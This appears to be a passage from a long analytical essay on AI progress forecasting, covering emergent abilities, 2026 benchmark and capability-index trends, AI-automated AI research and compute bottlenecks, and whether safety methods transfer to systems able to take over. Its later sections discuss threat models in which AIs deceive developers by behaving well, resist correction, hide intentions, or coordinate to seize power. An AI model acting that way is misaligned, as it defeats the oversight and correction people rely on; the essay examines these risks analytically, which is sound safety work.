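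In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. They found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the model's answer matches the correct one exactly, and the other only if the model rates the right option as the most probable.

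A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is the chance for one token raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
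| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The first rows look like no progress, especially on a test of 100 questions, where a model at 0.5 would probably score zero. Then the score rises sharply while accuracy per token keeps improving gradually. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. With more questions, they found that even small models did better than chance. They also created apparently emergent abilities in image-recognition networks just by choosing a suitable measure.

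So researchers could have predicted many of these jumps if they had measured the right thing. The jumps still matter. If an AI must complete ten steps in a row to break into a computer system, raising the success rate of each step from 80 to 95 per cent raises its overall success rate from 11 to 60 per cent. The system's owner faces that greater risk however gradually the steps improved, but an evaluator who had measured each step separately could have warned of it. Scoring may not explain every jump, either. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact matching could hide gradual gains, but they thought this explanation incomplete because some jumps appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a choice between categories.

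Later work partly supports both sides. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined earlier attempts to predict models' scores on particular tasks from their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. The scores closely followed a simple line in only 39 per cent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Even when training loss improves smoothly, it is therefore often not enough to forecast the abilities people care about.

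Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same kind of model many times from different random starting points. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that hadn't, and the probability that a model learned the task changed smoothly with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size might see a sudden jump or a steady climb in performance, depending partly on luck. This could matter a good deal for the largest models, since a developer can rarely afford to train one several times to measure how much the results vary.

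### Single tests and averages in 2026

The clearest recent jump was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system must work out for itself what to do. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent, according to the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation reported scores of 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

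The last score came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and it is the one to compare with other models' scores. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model. The score rose 37 points with no change of model, so a jump on a test like this can come partly from the software around the model.

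The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose more than a hundredfold in under six months, but measures that combine many tests moved far less. The Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts many benchmarks on one scale by estimating how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). That is a gain of about 16 points a year, only slightly faster than the trend of 14 points a year since September 2024, which Epoch AI reported in another September analysis.

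These results don't necessarily conflict. Scores on a single test tend to follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows, with a steep part in the middle. Going from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent multiplies the odds of success by about 330. If the index rose by roughly seven points over the same months, each point would have had to multiply the odds by about 2.3. That is a steep curve, but it doesn't require a jump in general ability. Developers may instead have made unusual progress on this kind of task, which had less effect on the index because it was averaged with other benchmarks. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

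Steady growth in a capability index doesn't guarantee steady effects, either. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Points on Epoch AI's index don't correspond to fixed amounts of economic value or danger, so the next seventeen points could matter much more than the last seventeen.

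The index has also changed pace once already. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. The new pace has lasted, so this is a discontinuity even in the strict sense. Extending the old trend from April 2024 to September 2026 would have given a score about 17 points too low, which is the gap between GPT-5 and Astra. That error equals about two years of progress at the old pace, far below the ten years that AI Impacts counts as a jump. Someone who noticed the new slope within a year or so could have forecast the index quite well from then on. Automated research might change the slope again.

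Cyber ability is a reason not to rely too much on the average. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that recent results on its cyber tasks exceeded its earlier trends. A developer who used the general index to forecast unauthorized actions would therefore have underestimated the ability most relevant to breaking into other people's computer systems. Grace would expect jumpy narrow trends to average out into a smooth broad one, except when one narrow trend is rising much faster than the rest. The overall record then bends upwards when that trend takes the lead, as altitude records did with rockets. In AI, one fast-growing ability could matter long before it much affected an average.

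METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure with a more natural unit. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Readings later in the year were closer to four months, and METR corrected some of its recent values downwards in March. The horizon was therefore also growing faster than its long-run trend, though the exact pace is uncertain.

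METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reported a time horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and noted that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. If the horizon was 16 hours in March and doubled every four months, a model on trend in September would have a horizon of about 45 hours. METR's tasks could not reliably distinguish that model from one with a horizon of 200 hours. A jump or a slowdown in this range could therefore happen without appearing on the chart.

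### Claims that survive a jump

Intermediate claims about the score on a single named test are the most fragile. Someone who predicted in March that no AI would pass 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027 was wrong by July. But Christiano and Yudkowsky could both expect a steep rise on a new test that starts near zero, so the mistake is weak evidence about whether a sudden gain in capability is coming. A strategy that depends on AI reaching a certain score by a certain date needs some support beyond past scores on that test.

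Claims about broad averages have held up better. A prediction that the Epoch index would gain between 12 and 18 points in the year after GPT-5 would have looked sensible at the time, and the pace up to Astra was within that range. Such a prediction helps people plan for general progress. To use it to test Christiano's view, they would also have to say beforehand how large and how long a departure from the trend would count against him. Otherwise, they could treat each change of pace as the new trend after the fact.

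A claim that weaker systems will come before stronger ones needs to specify a minimum gap between them. Without one, the claim is compatible with almost any outcome, including Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, because a gap of an hour would make it true. A better claim would be that at least six months will pass between the first model that completes a particular simulated attack one time in ten and the first that completes it nine times in ten. If the attack has ten equally hard steps, the success rate per step would rise from about 0.8 to 0.99 between those two models. Evaluators could measure performance on the steps during that period and check whether their forecasts for the whole attack were accurate.

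A jump would undermine the original patching claim about the next three model generations, because one generation might contain as much progress as the previous three. Its supporters could instead predict how many serious unauthorized actions evaluators will find per thousand hours of testing at each level of cyber ability. If a model arrived two years early, they could still compare its incident rate with the rate predicted for its level. A match would be fairly good evidence that patching still worked after a jump, at least for models whose ability the available tests can still measure. Supporters would need harder cyber tasks ready before the existing ones stopped giving useful results, as METR's did in May. Their prediction would no longer include dates, so a regulator who wanted to know how long there was to act would still have to rely on the trend over time.

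## AI that speeds up AI research

A regulator who relies on the trend in AI progress over time could go badly wrong even if no model ever jumps ahead of that trend. AI companies make progress partly by using more computing power (compute) and partly by writing better software, such as training methods that reach the same ability with less compute. People still lead most of the research behind that software. If AI took over that research, better software would produce better AI, which would in turn improve the software. This feedback loop could permanently change the growth rate without a sudden jump.

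### Two futures behind one trend

The direction of the change depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. Software quality here means how much AI can do with a given amount of compute.

Suppose that AI does all the research and compute stays fixed. For software quality to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But each doubling also lets the same computers do research twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

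If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 89 per cent as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each takes about 19 per cent longer, so progress slows. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take about three years with r at 1.2 and about twelve years with r at 0.8. When r is above 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, about 4.6 years in this example with r at 1.2. The formula gives infinitely good software by then, so it must stop applying at some point, but it could apply for long enough to matter a great deal.

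While people do the research, both values of r can produce the same trend in software quality. If the research workforce grows by a steady percentage each year, cumulative effort does too, and software quality grows exponentially whatever r is. Suppose software quality has been doubling every 12 months. Then r could be 1.2, with effort doubling every 14.4 months, or 0.8, with effort doubling every 9.6 months. Extending the curve gives the same forecast in both cases. If AI then took over the research at the same initial pace, the forecast would be too low in the first case and too high in the second.

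The difference also would not show immediately. If the first doubling after the handover took six months, the first two doublings would take 11.3 months in total with r at 1.2 and 13.1 months with r at 0.8, a gap small enough that ordinary measurement error could hide it.

Defenders of the continuity view can accept all of this and still say that the change is foreseeable. Anyone with data on research effort and software quality can estimate r before AI takes over the research. They can also estimate how much of the research AI already does and how far a shortage of compute would slow it down. The trend may mislead people even when its causes can be measured. With the Chicago pile, for example, people could foresee the chain reaction from neutron counts, though not from the pile's useful power.

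Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the comparison with a chain reaction almost exact by deriving a reproduction number for AI research. This number is the boost that a gain in AI's research ability gives to later research, multiplied by the fraction of the boost that survives into the next system, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

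In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing this number. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether a loop has started. If the number is 1.1, an extra gain grows by at most 10 per cent per development cycle. With a new cycle every six months, the gain would take more than three and a half years to double, so someone who watched only benchmark scores could easily miss this growth.

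### What the estimates of r are worth

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was large enough that r could easily be below 1.

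Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers. If software has been improving at a constant rate, r is that rate divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They used figures for leading companies, mostly OpenAI, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Each year, software efficiency roughly tripled, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and staff grew about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight among inputs because that is roughly its share of research spending. This gives an r of about 0.96.

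The number of papers on language models is a poor measure of the effort behind the models because it leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. The company figures leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than research in companies. Including it would lower the estimated growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they could not tell whether progress had sped up recently.

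I find it hard to see how better data alone could fix the other problem they raise, which is the model itself.

Economists designed the model for whole economies, in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In a software feedback loop, research labour might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which implies that enough of them could make unlimited progress in five minutes. It treats better AI as equivalent to more researchers, although infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little.

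The continuity reply has a gap, because a value of r estimated from human-led research is itself near-term evidence and may not transfer to AI-led research.

### When experiments need compute

The derivation above also assumed that research needs only labour. But AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas on computers, and a software feedback loop multiplies the labour without adding computers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model overstates the case for runaway growth if better software doesn't let these experiments run on much less computing power.

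The size of the overstatement depends on how well extra labour can substitute for compute. Ho and Whitfill consider a moderate case in which more labour always helps, but doubling labour alone achieves less than doubling both inputs. If compute has two thirds of the weight, the r that matters for the loop is a third of the measured r. That puts all their estimates below 1. The estimate of 0.96, for example, becomes 0.32, at which each doubling of software takes more than four times as long as the last. Under this assumption, the measured r would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate.

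If labour and compute are stronger complements than in the moderate case, unlimited labour speeds up research only to a ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula in which ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. ρ is zero in the moderate case, and lower values mean that replacement is harder. If the formula gives labour and compute equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

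| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

Small disagreements about ρ therefore lead to very different forecasts. Even with a ceiling of 30, a year's software progress could take about twelve days, so the old trend would not be a reliable guide.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the relation between compute and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline model found that the two are substitutes, in which case limited compute would not stop AI from continuing to speed up AI research. When they allowed for the growing size of the best models, which makes realistic experiments need more compute, they found that the two are complements. The same data thus support opposite conclusions,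 depending on whether researchers need to run experiments near the size of the largest models.

Some historical evidence counts against a tight bottleneck. The ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude, and if the two were strong complements, a shortage of one should have nearly halted progress. This evidence is weaker if progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, because those experiments have also become larger. Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck objection by arguing that AI could also speed up experiments and training runs.

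Some algorithms may work only with a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, progress would eventually stop too, however good the algorithms became. The paper cites evidence that algorithmic progress has so far favoured large training runs. If so, past software gains would be a poor guide to what AI could achieve with fixed compute.

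Experiments could narrow these disagreements before any handover to AI. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each group discovers. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies have enough compute to run these experiments at full scale. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

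### What companies reported in 2026

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude directs the work under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that this share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. It used its own models for the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges research could affect the whole series.

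Even if the ratings are right, the share of the work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If that work would otherwise take 26 per cent of the research time, doing it instantly would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so its total effect could be larger. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 put the overall effect below a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company found its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was going twice as fast.

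That is much less than people report about their own work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and a faster worker may also just spend longer waiting for someone else. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If AI made 80 per cent of a process ten times as fast and left the rest alone, the whole would go about 3.6 times as fast.

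AI can ease this limit by taking over new tasks or by doing its present tasks with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses one number for how fast AI's research output per unit of compute rises as technology improves, and another for how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. If that share stayed at 20 per cent, further efficiency gains would soon add little, but if it halved with each generation, the limit would keep easing. The paper leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it covers only half of the objection.

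Evidence about the quality of AI's research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in an April 2026 comparison, Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than people 64 per cent of the time, while Claude models released in 2025 did so 50 per cent of the time. They also quote OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This increase shows how much OpenAI values the work, but doesn't measure the resulting progress.

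METR tested progress more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and that each further one per cent gain took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. A program that has been studied so heavily is hard to improve, so AI might do better on code that has had less attention. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), likewise reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

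In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others published a paper whose tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already put the chance that an AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Neither forecast shows whether progress would then accelerate. If r is below 1 after allowing for compute, each doubling would take longer than the last even if AI did all the research.

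### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate this from the evidence so far. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. In their model, this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1: the response of research effort to more capable AI, the response of AI's capability to better software, and r.

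They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They measured capability with the Epoch index and put its response to better software at 6.5. Research effort must then rise by about 15 per cent for each additional point on the index, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of that month. If AI made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent, and the loop had a little under 60 per cent of the strength it needed. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean about 4 per cent a point and a loop with less than a third of the necessary strength.

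People should be cautious about taking reassurance from this calculation, because it averages over a period in which the effect was probably rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each point would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The calculation also depends heavily on r. If r is 2, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent and the loop would already sustain itself, while if r is 0.5, it rises to about 31 per cent.

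Cunningham and colleagues say the loop appears to be getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the nine economists who wrote the paper called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. The result is much more useful as a number to track than as evidence that the world is safely below the threshold.

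A loop that passed the threshold might also fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute to zero would halve the total, and then the gains would stop. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, because AI will probably help most where people can check results easily. Progress might therefore accelerate in software and mathematics while the rest of the economy changed slowly, so ordinary economic growth could be a poor warning sign here too.

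### How large a speed-up to expect

MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, software improvements will bring as much progress in one year as now takes three to five. He puts the chance of a much larger software explosion at 10 to 20 per cent and says he could change his mind.

A speed-up of that size doesn't require r to be above 1. Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year, and a huge new AI workforce makes the first doubling eight times as fast. If r is 0.8, progress then slows, but the first year still brings about four and a half years' worth of normal software progress. If r is 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite in the formula in under nine months. An observer would see the same eightfold speed-up at the start in both cases. A forecaster could wait for the pace to settle and make reasonable plans again in the first case, but in the second only the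 limits of software or compute would stop the acceleration.

Compute may not stay fixed either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the amount of research AI can do is growing about 25-fold a year, because each year companies have 2.5 times as much compute for running models and the models need about a tenth as much compute for the same work. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. If AI came to contribute as much research as people while these trends continued, total research effort would suddenly grow far faster than before, even without a self-sustaining software loop. More capable AI could also earn the money to buy more computers, although building power stations and chip factories takes longer than copying software.

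If MacAskill's guess is right, three model generations that now take two years might take about six months. Developers using the patching strategy would then have a quarter of the time to find and repair faults, and AI might be doing much of that work.

### Observations that would change the chance of a break

The most informative result would be a company showing that its overall research had sustained more than twice its earlier pace, after accounting for growth in compute and staff. In a METR survey of August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is 70 per cent likely to show such a research speed-up within the next two years if the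 growth rate is about to change lastingly, and 20 per cent likely if it isn't. Someone who started at 20 per cent for a lasting change should go up to about 47 per cent on seeing the speed-up, and down to about 9 per cent if two years passed without it.

Testing successive models could show whether the gain in research productivity per index point is approaching 15 per cent. A rise from 5 to 10 to 14 per cent would be more worrying than a steady 10. A break would also seem more likely if research teams with restricted compute made nearly as much progress as others, or if AI began to find new model designs instead of mostly tuning existing code. It would seem less likely if software gains kept slowing while AI did more of the research, or if discoveries from small experiments repeatedly failed in large training runs.

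The share of code that AI writes is much less useful, because it can approach 100 per cent while review or experiments still limit the pace of research. A steep benchmark curve is similarly weak evidence, since more spending can also produce one. Most of the useful figures are private. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research, and they ask companies to publish it.

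Figures from a single company could still mislead. In Burtsev's model, improvements that spread between companies can make the whole industry self-amplifying even when no single company is. For example, if two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Each could truthfully report that its own loop was too weak to sustain itself, so an outside body would need to measure how quickly one company's discoveries speed up research at the other.

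## Whether safety results carry over to much stronger systems

Even if AI progress stayed on trend, a developer using the patching strategy would eventually have to rely on safety methods that it had tried only on weaker models. The argument that this will go wrong has four steps. Developers work out their methods on systems that could not take over if they tried. The methods must then work on systems that could. If they fail there, nobody can repair the failure. And the later conditions differ from the earlier ones in ways that nobody can safely reproduce in advance, because an experiment that gave an AI a real chance to take over would be as dangerous as the event it was meant to prepare for.

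Anyone who expects AI to become that powerful will find most of this hard to deny. The dispute is mainly about how much the difference in conditions matters.

### From the first critical try to the sharp left turn

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. He granted that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems, but argued that alignment has to work on the first critical try with a dangerous system. He thought that people with unlimited retries would learn within a hundred years which ideas worked. He set a low standard for success, and would have accepted a powerful AI that carried out some enormous, useful task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

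Yudkowsky also argued that some problems will stay hidden until late, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of superintelligence's alignment problems will appear after it. Developers could try to produce the late problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them, and find solutions that still work on the real versions.

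The last requirement is hard to meet even if the solutions are good. Suppose five dangerous problems appear late, and each laboratory solution has an independent 80 per cent chance of working on the real problem. The chance that all five work is only about a third, rising to 77 per cent if each solution has a 95 per cent chance. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, because one general method might solve all five problems or none.

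Soares described a related worry, which he called the sharp left turn, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expected that an AI's abilities would at some point start to generalise far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its good behaviour would not. Yudkowsky's list gives a reason for the difference. When an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects it, so training pushes very different systems towards the same accurate picture of the world. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training examples but departs from what the developers wanted elsewhere. His historical example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, and the intelligence it produced eventually took people to the Moon, but people also used that intelligence to invent contraception, which lets them have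 fewer children.

Barnett and colleagues think evolution is a poor comparison for AI training. Natural selection could shape the brain only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with what a brain learns in a lifetime, whereas AI training adjusts every parameter directly. They prefer to compare training to upbringing. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. This is a good reason to expect training to control behaviour more tightly than evolution did, but a weaker reason to expect the same control in conditions that training never covered, since a person with that upbringing might think differently once they could profit from lending.

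### A threshold without a jump

The sharp left turn is a claim about how AI will change internally, and it is easiest to imagine as a fast change. The gap between Before and After, which Yudkowsky and Soares made central to their 2025 book, does not depend on internal change or on speed. *iabied paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a review of the book, says that they used to argue from a fairly sudden takeoff and still sound as if they do, though the book attempts a broader picture. That may be a fair description of how they write, but in the book's own disaster story, AI stalls at around human level.

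The argument does need a threshold of power. One defender of the book imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army never jumps in size, but one day it is large enough to overthrow him. Until then, the general has a good reason to obey whether he is loyal or not. If the ruler knew how many soldiers a coup takes, he could predict the day quite accurately from the trend, but he still couldn't predict what the general would do when it came.

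Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) develops the point with examples from engineering and war. The most relevant one for the patching strategy is Viking 1, a NASA Mars lander. Nobody could visit it to make repairs, so its engineers built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, after it had worked on Mars for six years, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another. Engineers could patch only faults that left the update system working. An AI that could resist correction would similarly take away its developers' ability to patch it.

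NASA lost the Mars Observer spacecraft three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew all the relevant physics, but nobody had reproduced such a long, slow leak in zero gravity. Yudkowsky thinks all that knowledge brought the mission close to success but was not enough to save it.

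His third example answers people who say there will be many tries. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that would easily have held in the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an invading army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to move troops there. In 1940 Germany came through faster, and France fell. French soldiers could lose many small fights without losing the war, and the German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France still had no time to learn what was wrong with the line and rebuild it. Similarly, the founders of a shoe company can redesign the shoe as often as they like, but most get only one attempt at building the company.

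These examples counter the mistaken beliefs that a gradual process must leave time for correction and that many small tries add up to a second chance at the whole. But the examples are poor evidence about how likely failure is, because Yudkowsky chose cases that failed. He acknowledges that most space probes succeed. One commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try at its plan for invading France, and the plan worked.

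Yudkowsky argues from these cases to near-certain failure by adding that AI companies understand their systems far less well than NASA understood space, and that the move to superintelligence will change conditions far more than a rocket launch does. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second is plausible, but a large change in conditions doesn't necessarily break the method. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has made this objection by pointing out that a machine built in America will usually work in Australia despite the enormous distance. It might fail if it plugs into the wall, though, because Australian sockets supply about twice the voltage.

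In alignment, the option of taking over could be the equivalent of the voltage. Yudkowsky notes that lending somebody ten dollars won't reveal whether they can be trusted with a billion. The person is no cleverer when the sum is larger, but stealing has become worthwhile. So even if weak and strong systems are otherwise similar, someone who thinks safety methods will transfer needs a reason to think they will still work once a system has the option of taking over.

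### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to define a first critical try. He ties it to the first time AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, and distinguishes four kinds of such advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | Prospects for preventing it, in Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without help from other AIs | Reasonable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with each AI |
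| Coordination | A group of AIs, able to coordinate, try together | Worse, because people will probably use some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power separately within a short period | Worse still, because cutting off communication between AIs doesn't prevent it |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power separately over a long period | Better than for the short-term kind, because people have longer to notice and correct each case |

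Each kind calls for different near-term evidence. Tests on one model at a time might be enough to judge whether that model could take over by itself, but they could miss a group's ability to coordinate. Correlation is a particular problem for incident rates, because an average doesn't show whether failures happen together. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster could make seizing power more attractive to many AIs at once, or that one AI's attempt could prompt others to join in. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each misbehave on one day in a thousand. If the days are random, about one copy misbehaves each day, and the operators can probably cope. If all the copies misbehave on the same day, the operators face a thousand failures at once, even though the average rate is the same.

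Carlsmith also separates having only one critical try from being unable to learn enough beforehand. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since someone who is fatally poisoned can't learn from the mistake. People still drink bottled water because it is almost never poisoned. The Moon landing was a much harder critical try, and it succeeded because engineers had practised in conditions that were less dangerous and similar enough. So having a single try is alarming only if failure is fairly likely, and practice can often make failure less likely. Carlsmith thinks much of the concern about AI is that such practice won't work, particularly if AIs act to defeat attempts to learn about their motives.

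This distinction helps both sides be more precise but doesn't make the problem smaller. Carlsmith adds that people may not know when the first critical try is happening, and that more critical tries may follow. If each of five successive models can take over, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of trying, the chance that at least one tries is 23 per cent. A commenter under *Irretrievability* argues that most of the increase in AI's intelligence will come after people have stopped contributing much. Well-meaning AIs would then have to keep building well-meaning successors without making a mistake that nobody corrects.

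### Correction along the way

Barnett and colleagues support their continuum argument with an example in which people use genetic engineering to make each generation cleverer. After enough generations, the enhanced humans could easily defeat everybody else. But humanity would have had more than one try at making genetic engineering safe, because earlier generations would have shown problems while ordinary people could still deal with them.

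Yudkowsky and Soares offer a competing analogy, in which people enslave young dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly makes little difference, because once grown they will act together to kill their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. But the same objection applies to the genetic engineering example, since nobody has bred superhumans. That example seems reassuring largely because enhanced children would presumably have ordinary human motives, and the two sides dispute whether AIs have anything similar.

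Gradual progress could lower the total risk by letting people repair early failures. Suppose there are ten steps between today's models and the first that could take over, and safety methods have a 5 per cent chance of failing at each. If every failure were fatal, the total risk would be about 40 per cent. If people can repair any failure at the first nine steps, only the last step counts, and the risk is 5 per cent. This holds even if a failure at the last step is irreversible, but it requires the last step to be much like the others. If methods have a 50 per cent chance of failing there, because the AI has an option it never had before, the risk is 50 per cent however well the first nine steps went.

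An alignment researcher who replied to the book thinks the last step will be like the others. He imagines a series of models that gradually get more responsibility, like an employee promoted from intern to running a town and then a province. For the last step to be different, every model would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He finds that very unlikely and expects to see larger and larger failures. Critics answered that a developer who trains away each visible failure might be left with an AI that doesn't consider a takeover as long as it would lose. He conceded that people might explain the failures away, but said humanity would then have had many chances and missed them all.

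In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims: that alignment has to work on the first critical try, and that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that. He accepts the first but rejects the second, and expects researchers to learn a great deal by trial and error, partly from small models built to show the failures they fear. Yudkowsky's list does not literally make the second claim, but it is so negative about most of what people could learn that the misreading is understandable.

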